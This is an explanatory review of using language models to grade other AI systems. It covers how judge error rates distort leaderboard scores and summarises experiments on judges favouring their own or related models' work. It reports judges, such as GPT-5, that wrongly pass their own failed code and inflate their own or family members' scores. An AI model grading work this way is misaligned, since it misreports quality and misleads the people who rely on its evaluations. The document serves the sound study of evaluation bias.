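# Using frontier language models to grade other AI systems: reliability, bias towards their own work, and sceptical grading

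## How one model grades another, and how its errors change the score

An AI judge is a language model that grades another AI system's output against stated criteria. Companies use judges to choose between versions of a product, benchmark makers use them to fill leaderboards, and outside evaluators use them to estimate what a new model can do. The main reason to use a judge is that it costs less than human experts. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that requires 14,284 pass-or-fail verdicts for each model. Architects, radiologists and tax preparers helped write the tasks, but hardly anyone could afford to pay them for that many verdicts each time a company releases a model.

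According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a developer needs a judge once checking the output takes interpretation. Much automatic grading doesn't. A fixed rule can check the arithmetic of a drug dose, but it can't decide whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in a visit, such as a medicine that the patient stopped because of side effects.

Using one model to grade another became common in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare answers from chatbots and checked its choices against about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from members of the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. The paper also helped establish the usual name for the practice, LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language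 model). The 80% figure measures agreement about which of two chat replies people prefer, so it doesn't show how reliably GPT-4 can judge whether a tax schedule is right.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company, an independent tester, builds an index for comparing language models. In version 5.0.1, five of the nine tests, carrying 60% of the weight, use language models as judges for some or all of the grading. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades HLE-Diamond (1,000 hard exam questions), GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) and a test of factual knowledge. GPT-6 Luna, also from OpenAI, grades code changes in FrontierCode 2.0 alongside ordinary software tests. The fifth test uses panels of models from three companies. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index* gives less detail about its grading, listing Gemini 4 Carbon at 79.7% on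 legal work and identifying the grader only as "a Judge LM".

### What the judge receives and what it returns

Every judge receives at least the task and the graded model's output. Most also receive something to measure the output against, which can greatly reduce grading errors. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it also had a reference solution, it did so in only 3 of 20. In HLE-Diamond, the judge likewise compares the model's final answer with an answer key, which leaves it fairly little to decide. Open-ended work has no such key, and benchmark makers use four common formats to grade it.

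In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives one task and two answers, and it picks the better answer or declares a tie. Artificial Analysis uses this format for GDPval-AA, a set of 220 work tasks from 44 occupations. The software randomly labels two submissions A and B, then sends them to one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The results of many such matches are combined into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. These ratings give the odds that one model's work beats another's, but they don't measure how much of that work a client would accept, because a judge can pick the better of two answers even when both are bad.

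A judge can instead score a single output on a scale. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took recorded sessions in which an AI agent had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the mistake, and had nine models produce the next step. Three judges then scored each step from 0 to 5 against written descriptions of each score, and a mean of 4 or more counted as a pass. In one session, an installation had failed with an error message that listed several fixes. Kimi-K3 applied one of them and scored 4, 4 and 5. Claude Opus 4.8 only rechecked which packages were present, and all three judges gave it a 2. The pass rate in this format depends heavily on the pass mark. Lowering the mark to 3 would raise each model's pass rate or leave it the same, without any change in the models.

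A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, the task, the answer and one criterion per call, but withholds the source document and the name of the graded model. The marks can be combined in different ways. Mercor ranks models by the average share of criteria met, while the headline figure for GDP.pdf is the share of attempts that meet every criterion.

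The newest format gives the judge tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the approach, describes an evaluator that runs checks and considers the results before giving a verdict. In the Google DeepMind benchmark, the judge is GPT-6 Luna, running as an agent in a sealed-off computer. It opens the files that the graded model produced, renders pages as images and runs code to inspect spreadsheet formulas. For each criterion, it returns a verdict, a justification and the files it relied on. Singh and colleagues chose this design because extracted text leaves out charts and an image of a spreadsheet hides its formulas. The judge never receives the task's input files, and each criterion states the expected value, so a mistake in the rubric would directly affect the score.

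To measure how often this judge was wrong, Singh and colleagues had three experts grade one output from each of 50 tasks. Against the experts' majority verdict, the judge wrongly passed 7.1% of the criteria that the output had failed and wrongly failed 2.1% of those it had met. Even with error rates this low, a flawless output would often be marked down, because the tasks average 71 criteria each. If the judge's mistakes were independent, such an output would pass all 71 only about 22% of the time (0.979 to the power of 71). Largely for this reason, the team doesn't report an all-criteria score, which it calls brittle. The error rate for single criteria is therefore little guide to the error rate for whole tasks unless one knows how the benchmark combines the marks.

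### Who grades whom

A model may grade itself, another model from the same developer (its family), or another company's system. In *TraceDance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 grade themselves, since both are on the judging panel and among the nine models under test. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures bias separately for these cases. It notes that the line between families is blurry, because many models from different companies share training data or have learned from one another's output.

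The distinction matters because of self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. Pombal and colleagues found it even when a program could check every criterion. A single leaderboard often mixes the arrangements. GPT-6 Luna grades Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which come from other companies, and GPT-6 Astra, which comes from its own family, and all three scores appear in the same column.

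Singh and colleagues picked an OpenAI judge to avoid favouring Google's own model. They saw no sign of family preference, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. This is weak evidence, because a judge can score a model too generously and still rank it last. Comparing the judge's mistakes on Astra with its mistakes on the other models would show whether it did. Artificial Analysis takes a different precaution on its legal benchmark. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade every criterion, and the score is the average of the three.

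### The pass-rate equation

Suppose a judge returns only pass or fail. Two numbers then describe its accuracy. The true-pass rate is the share of acceptable work that it accepts, and the false-pass rate is the share of unacceptable work that it accepts. The true rate is the share of the graded model's work that really is acceptable, according to gold labels: verdicts that evaluators treat as the truth, whether from an expert, an answer key or a checking program. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these numbers produce the score that ends up on the leaderboard:

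reported rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

If a judge has a true-pass rate of 90%, it accepts 90% of acceptable answers, and if its false-pass rate is 10%, it also accepts 10% of unacceptable ones. When a weak model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard test and only 3% are acceptable, this judge accepts 27 of the 30 acceptable attempts and 97 of the 970 unacceptable ones. The leaderboard then shows 124 passes, or 12.4%, which is about four times the model's true rate, and nearly four in five of those passes are mistakes.

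If the same judge grades 1,000 attempts by a model with a true success rate of 50%, it accepts 450 of the 500 good attempts and 50 of the 500 bad ones, so the reported rate is also 50%. The judge makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 attempts for both models, but for the stronger model the wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out. The weaker model produces so few good attempts and so many bad ones that nearly all the mistakes are wrong acceptances, which raise its score. The same judge can therefore be accurate for one model and wrong by a factor of four for another, and a reader can't tell which is the case from "90% accurate" alone.

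The table gives the reported rate for three judges. The second judge is the example Lee and colleagues use. The third has the error rates Singh and colleagues measured, applied to single criteria.

| True rate | True-pass 90%, false-pass 10% | True-pass 90%, false-pass 30% | True-pass 97.9%, false-pass 7.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 7.1% |
| 3% | 12.4% | 31.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 42.0% | 25.3% |
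| 50% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 75% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% |

Each judge's score is correct at only one true rate. The judge overstates the model's performance below that rate and understates it above. The rate equals the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the false-pass rate and the share of good work that the judge rejects: 50% for the first judge, 75% for the second and about 77% for the third. As the top row shows, a model that gets nothing right still scores 10% with the first judge, which is a problem for anyone using a hard test to find out whether a new ability has appeared. Even the careful agent judge in the last column more than triples a true rate of 3%.

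Anyone who knows a judge's two rates can run the equation backwards to recover the true rate, though estimating them takes gold labels.

### Random, systematic and correlated errors

The equation counts mistakes without asking where they come from, and the source decides what an evaluator can do about them.

Some error is random, meaning the judge can return different verdicts when it grades the same output twice. A larger test does not remove the effect of this error on the score. If the first judge in the table flipped one verdict in ten at random, a test of a million items would still give about 12.4% for the 3% model, with a narrower margin of error around that wrong figure. Grading each item several times does help. A majority vote over three independent runs would cut a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and the reported rate would fall to about 5.6%. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial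 spreadsheets, checks for random error by having its judge regrade 90 attempts three times each.

Repeating the grading does not remove systematic error, because the judge errs in the same direction each time. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) graded customer-service conversations with GPT-4.1 and then with GPT-5. GPT-5 gave pass rates up to 17 percentage points higher, largely because it counted most cases that the agent had handed over to a human as successes, on the grounds that the agent had tried everything it could. *MBABench-2.0* found the opposite on spreadsheets, where stronger judges flagged more violations, so the direction of a judge's error has to be measured.

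Judges also react to features that have little to do with quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five judges strongly preferred text with markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that, in every language tested, judges favoured whichever answer came first, and that some also rewarded length more than people do. The effect of order varies widely between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, where 0 means that order has no effect.

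The obvious remedy for one judge's quirks is a panel, and here correlated errors get in the way. These are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

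effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges together gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, far below the near-certainty that nine independent opinions would suggest. People also disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

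*SynthAVE* (2026) found something similar in the labelling of online products, where a panel of 21 judge set-ups was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Using another company's model therefore adds some independence, but less than one might expect.

### Level and ranking

Judges are often better at ranking models than at measuring how good each one is in absolute terms. Suppose a judge accepts good work at the same rate for every graded model, and likewise for bad work. If it accepts good work more often than bad, the equation gives a score that rises in a straight line with the model's true score, so the ranking is right even though every score may be wrong.

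However, the judge's errors shrink the gaps between models' scores. With the 90% and 10% judge, a model that doubles its true rate from 3% to 6% moves on the leaderboard from 12.4% to 14.8%, so a real doubling looks like a modest increase. That is acceptable for choosing between two products, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability, because that decision depends on the true rate.

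Even the ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models, as they sometimes do. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 percentage points when the answers were marked against the answer key. The uncorrected scores from two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points on the same answers.

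The reversal happened because the judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Mistral Large's true-pass rate minus its false-pass rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 would be no better than guessing. Family preference cannot explain the reversal, since one of the two judges was a Gemma model and it marked the other Gemma model down. The 95% confidence intervals around both wrong results excluded zero, so they did not reveal the error.

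## Experiments on whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference distorts a score by making the judge's error rates depend on whether it wrote the answer it is grading. Studies with better controls have found other explanations for much of the early evidence of this bias. The remaining bias varies widely between judges, and some judges mark their own work down.

### The early finding and its proposed causes

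In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had language models compare summaries of news articles, including some the models had written themselves. The models tended to favour their own summaries. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it favoured that text, which suggested that recognition might be causing the bias.

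Later in 2024, Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri proposed that judges might favour their own answers without recognising them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a given language model. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it generates them from words to which it assigns high probability. If judges reward low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it, they will favour their own answers.

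If judges favour their own answers because the wording is familiar, another model's answer should get the same bonus whenever the judge assigns it the same probability. If they do so because they recognise their own work, telling a judge that it wrote an answer might raise the score even when that is false.

But a strong model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better, in which case there is no bias to explain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem in one line:

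chance that the judge picks its own answer = σ(quality gap + bias)

The quality gap is how much better the judge's answer is than its rival's, and the bias is the undeserved extra credit the judge gives its own answer. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 giving 50%. Early studies measured only the left-hand side, which is how often the judge picks its own answer. A rate of 80% could come entirely from a large quality gap or entirely from a large bias.

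### Separating bias from quality

One way to find the quality gap is to use questions with a right answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 maths problems (MATH500), the multiple-choice exam MMLU and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answered the questions and then compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge received every pair in both orders, to offset any preference for the first answer.

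The team then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. A judge's choice of its own answer was legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if the rival's was. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, the choice was legitimate 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen still chose it 86% of the time on maths problems and 73% of the time on MMLU.

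These results are compatible. If a judge always picked its own answer without reading either one, and was usually right, nearly all its choices would be legitimate, but it would make the harmful choice every time it was wrong. The 96.6% therefore mainly reflects Qwen2.5-72B's ability at maths, and the 86% is more informative about how it judges. Across the eleven judges, models that did better on the maths problems and the exam also tended to stick to their own wrong answers more often.

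For open-ended work, Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the answer key with a panel of three models that were not under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Each panel model compared each pair of answers, and the majority verdict served as the gold label. The bias score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself minus the share that the panel awards to that judge.

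On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama as judge awarded Qwen 50.0%. The older method would have counted that gap as self-preference. The panel awarded Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers. The panel is only a rough guide, since its verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

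Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that small models were far more biased than large ones. The bias score was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4 for Llama-3.1-70B (the B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). This seemed to contradict the finding that stronger models are more likely to favour their own answers when those answers are wrong.

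### Guessing on hard questions looks like bias

Suppose a model's answers are worse than its rival's 92% of the time, and the model judges between them at random because it can't tell good answers from bad. It picks its own answer in half of the comparisons, although that answer is better in only 8%. Its bias score is then 42 points, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B, yet it has no preference for its own answers, since it would pick any other model's bad answers just as often.

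Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this problem. They start with a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also lost to the same rival on the same question, and record the probability again. The question and the rival's answer stay the same, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favour. Self-preference is the difference:

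self-preference = chance of voting for its own losing answer − chance of voting for another model's losing answer

The team reran four earlier studies with this control, including the news summaries and the experiments of both Chen teams. The tests covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, judges' general difficulty with these questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. Half of the results lost statistical significance.

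The Qwen2.5 models' results on AlpacaEval show the effect of the control. Roytburg and colleagues report two of the figures, and the middle column is calculated from them.

| Qwen2.5 model | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for another model's losing answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
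| 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model votes more or less at random, whoever wrote the answer. The 32B model is much better at rejecting bad answers, but it votes for its own about twice as often as for other models'. With the control, bias grows with model size, at least in this family, whereas without it bias seems to shrink. The small models' scores came mostly from guessing, which largely explains why the two Chen teams seemed to disagree about the effect of size.

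The control also casts doubt on the finding that started this line of research. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries about half the time, but for other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. The samples were small (59 to 173 examples) and GPT-5 supplied most of the gold labels, so I wouldn't conclude much about GPT-4 from this.

A model that gets a sum wrong tends to accept the same wrong result from any source, which could also look like self-preference if the third model had made a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the third model gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The estimates were noisier but consistent with the main results.

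The remaining bias was concentrated in certain tasks and models. On the maths problems, only two of the eleven judges still showed a significant preference for their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B had the larger preference, at 20 points, but this was based on only 20 examples. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still showed a significant preference, and Llama-3.3-70B had the largest, at 23 points.

### Newer judges lean both ways

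Most of those models date from 2024. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 mostly newer ones on 100 AlpacaEval prompts. Two further models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and the study treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. It then counted how often each judge chose its own answer over an equally good one, whichever was shown first. As a baseline, it subtracted how often the same judge chose a given answer when other models had written both.

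LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 22.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers, choosing them 19.3% of the time compared with a baseline of 42.2%. In total, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral.

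Yang and colleagues stress that stronger models often show more self-preference, as LongCat-Flash-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.2 do, but they found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Of the thirteen judges that could reliably tell a much better answer from a much worse one, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers and three were roughly neutral.

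The baseline doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. As defined, it counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it measures how consistently a judge decides rather than which qualities it favours. A judge that favours long answers, and also writes them, would still appear to favour itself. The effect on a leaderboard would be the same even if the judge didn't recognise its own work.

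Pombal and colleagues found the most striking case of self-preference in a task with objective criteria. They gave twelve judges solutions to programming problems from LiveCodeBench and asked whether the code would pass each of 5,685 tests, then ran the code to get the correct answers. GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own code would pass 128 of the 337 tests it had failed, or 38%. For code by models from other families, its average false-pass rate was 1.9%.

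A strong model's mistakes may simply be subtler and harder for any judge to catch, so the team compared GPT-5's code only with code that the twelve judges had found about equally hard to grade. In the three hardest groups, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures. On the tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio was 5.5, with a wide margin of error (3.1 to 12.8).

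The matched code failed the same tests, but may have failed them for different reasons. If GPT-5 overlooks a flaw when writing code, it may well overlook the same flaw when grading it. Part of the ratio could therefore come from GPT-5 missing the same flaws twice rather than from favouritism. An evaluator would have to discount the grade in either case.

The 128 wrong passes add only slightly more than 2 percentage points to this score, because GPT-5's code failed only about 6% of the tests. On a harder benchmark where the code failed half the tests, the same 38% false-pass rate would add 19 points.

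Pombal and colleagues also measured the effect on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. They used the majority vote of five judges from different companies as the reference. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6. The other ten judges changed their own scores by between −2.1 and +2.6 points. The paper's headline figure of up to 10 points comes from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that few benchmark makers would choose as a judge. GPT-5's increase is more worrying because it is large enough to reorder closely ranked models.

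On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria in conversations about communication and emergency referrals, but there was no sign that it was stronger for instruction-following criteria than for accuracy criteria.

### Telling the judge who wrote the work

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean university KAIST gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model selected 20 sentences as most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The models wrote no story text, so their writing styles could not identify them. A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

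The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounted for the severity of each judge and the quality of each model's selections. The average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but effectively zero (0.003 points) without the two judges that had given almost everything the same few scores. A second analysis, which kept all ten judges but let the bias differ from judge to judge, also found no significant average effect.

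However, that second analysis found considerable variation between judges, of 0.4 to 0.6 points depending on the quality they were scoring. Self-preference disappeared on average in this task, but individual judges may still have been biased, because an average near zero can include judges that lean in opposite directions, as the 20 models on AlpacaEval did.

In a second experiment, the team told the judges who had made each selection, and half the time this was false. For each judge, the team assembled 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost the same when grading blind. The judge then graded each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model".

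On average, the "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher than the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and left the rest about the same, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. The true author made no difference, but this adds little to the blind result because the team had matched the pairs on the judge's own blind scores.

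The labels also affected grades for full-length research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the judges did not simply favour everything labelled as their own.

Many benchmarks hide the name of the graded model, so this effect may not apply to them. It matters more when a model reviews and revises its own drafts, because the set-up often makes clear who wrote them.

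### Why the results differ

The task explains part of the disagreement. A model grading code it wrote can reward familiar wording and repeat its own mistakes, but it can do neither when grading a selection of ready-made sentences. The blind result from KAIST is therefore compatible with the coding result, and it is weak evidence against the perplexity explanation, which is about wording. The grading format also matters. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on an instruction-following test when judges compared two answers than when they graded one at a time. The two Chen teams, Roytburg and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues used comparisons, while the KAIST judges scored one selection at a time.

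The studies also differ in how they establish quality. Answer keys and software tests are the most reliable methods. For open-ended work, all the studies relied at some point on other language models, whose errors may overlap with those of the judge under test and so hide some of its bias. Pombal and colleagues saw signs of this on HealthBench. When they removed OpenAI's model from the reference panel, GPT-5's measured leniency towards its own failures rose from 1.54 to 1.67 times its leniency towards other models' failures.

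It is still unclear how far judges favour their own answers because the wording is familiar and how far because they recognise the answers as their own. Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges, whose internal probabilities researchers can inspect. Among the answers that each judge found most probable, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own failed code as other models', so familiar wording can't be the whole explanation. The bias was more closely linked to recognition. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified code as its own and 0.72 when it failed to, meaning that it was then harsher on its own code than on other models'. This is still a correlation, since the code that a judge recognises may differ in other ways from the code that it doesn't. The KAIST labels show that information about authorship can change a score,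 but not that judges infer authorship in blind grading.

Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful choices substantially. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for guessing, they found mixed results, and some Qwen models became more biased. More reasoning effort didn't help GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the instruction-following test.

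Other remedies have reduced the bias more, but have not removed it. Yang and colleagues asked four of the more biased judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, which cut the bias by an average of 31.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4.

Once the controls are applied, the bias that remains depends on the judge and the task. The larger Qwen2.5 models favour their own losing answers to everyday requests, and GPT-5 is far too lenient on its own faulty code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses other answers over its own when they are equally good, but it is somewhat lenient on its own code. No single correction would fix all of these scores, so an evaluator has to measure each judge's bias on the kind of work it will grade. None of these experiments tested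 GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna, which now do much of the grading on the leaderboards described earlier.

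## Experiments with judges from other companies

The simplest precaution against self-preference is to use a judge from another company. This also avoids family preference, the tendency of some judges to overrate other models from their own developer. But it doesn't make the judge independent of the model it grades, because that model may have been trained on the judge's output, and the two may make the same mistakes.

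### Family preference measured against human scores

To avoid mistaking good work for favouritism, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the measure of quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy, and the same nine models then scored the answers using the same rubric. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for the quality being scored, the statistical model was:

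judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + own-work bonus + family bonus + error

Leniency is how generously the judge scores every answer, and sensitivity is how closely its scores follow the human scores. The own-work bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers by related models. If people score two answers equally but the judge consistently scores the one by a related model higher, the difference counts towards the family bonus.

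The GPT and Claude judges inflated the scores of other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between models, since most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. A difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the amount by which judges inflated the scores of their own outputs.

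Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge favours a style that people don't care about, and other models in its family happen to write in that style, their method counts this as family preference. The human scores were also noisy. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but most answers got high marks, so much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The results were similar when the team replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside the family, and when it controlled for answer length.

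### A panel in which every family grades every other

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference by comparing how different judges graded the same answers. The study used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own text. A family's support is its average result from a given judge, with a win counting as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0.

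The obvious test is whether Qwen's judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families. It does, by 62% to an average of 46%. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel, and the other three judges also gave Qwen 54.4% support. The fairer comparison therefore keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

family lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other families' judges

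The last column of the table shows the result of the obvious test, calculated from the published figures.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family lift (points) | Obvious test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges have the same lift, although the obvious test makes Qwen's look heavily biased and Yi's look fair. Yi's answers were the weakest, which hid its judge's favouritism. The average lift across the four families was 6.7 points, and it hardly changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality using human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons. (Llama's lift comes from unrounded figures.)

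Judges may favour their relatives' answers partly because they find the text easier to predict. The team recorded the probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The judges gave their relatives' text about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) that they gave other text. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect of sharing a family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiar wording causes 61% of the bias, since something else, such as shared training data, could make text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. A smaller family effect remained after the adjustment, much as familiar wording explained only part of the judges' leniency towards their own code.

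The judges in this experiment were also inconsistent, changing their verdict in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. Gemma did so in 78.8%. The study counted these reversals as ties, which cancels the effect of order but also hides any favouritism in those comparisons. The average lift was 21.1 points among comparisons with consistent verdicts, although these came disproportionately from the steadier judges. The 6.7-point figure is therefore a rough estimate for these four older families and weak evidence of how large the lift would be for a current commercial judge.

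In a more recent study, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters graded the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Sharing a family also didn't help a judge recognise the author's character. Since companies now train their models' characters deliberately, replacing one company's judge with another's can change a score even if neither judge favours its own company's models.

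A lift of 6.7 points matters more when the graded models are close together. In a snapshot of the top ten on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, neighbouring models were typically about 1.1 percentage points apart, and the lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps. The lift and the gaps measure different things, but a judge from outside the family is clearly worth having when a few points decide the ranking.

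### When the graded model learned from the judge

A graded model may have learned from a judge's answers even if the two come from different companies, because developers often train models on answers written by other models, known as synthetic data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such models the judge's students, and tested in *Preference Leakage* whether the judge favours them.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. Each student therefore carried the name of one company but had learned to answer from another company's model. The team paired students with different teachers and had both teachers judge the contests. For each student, it calculated:

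leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

The published score is the average for the two students. If each teacher gave its own student 60% of the contests and the other teacher gave that student 40%, the score would be 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but with GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero for both groups of students. A score of zero means the two judges agreed about the students, which doesn't show that either was fair. GPT-4o and Llama may have rewarded the same features in an answer, in which case each could have favoured the other's students as much as its own.

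Li and colleagues also tested more distant relationships, using Mistral students and the families of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is the judge's student, reusing its own training prompts | 19.3% |
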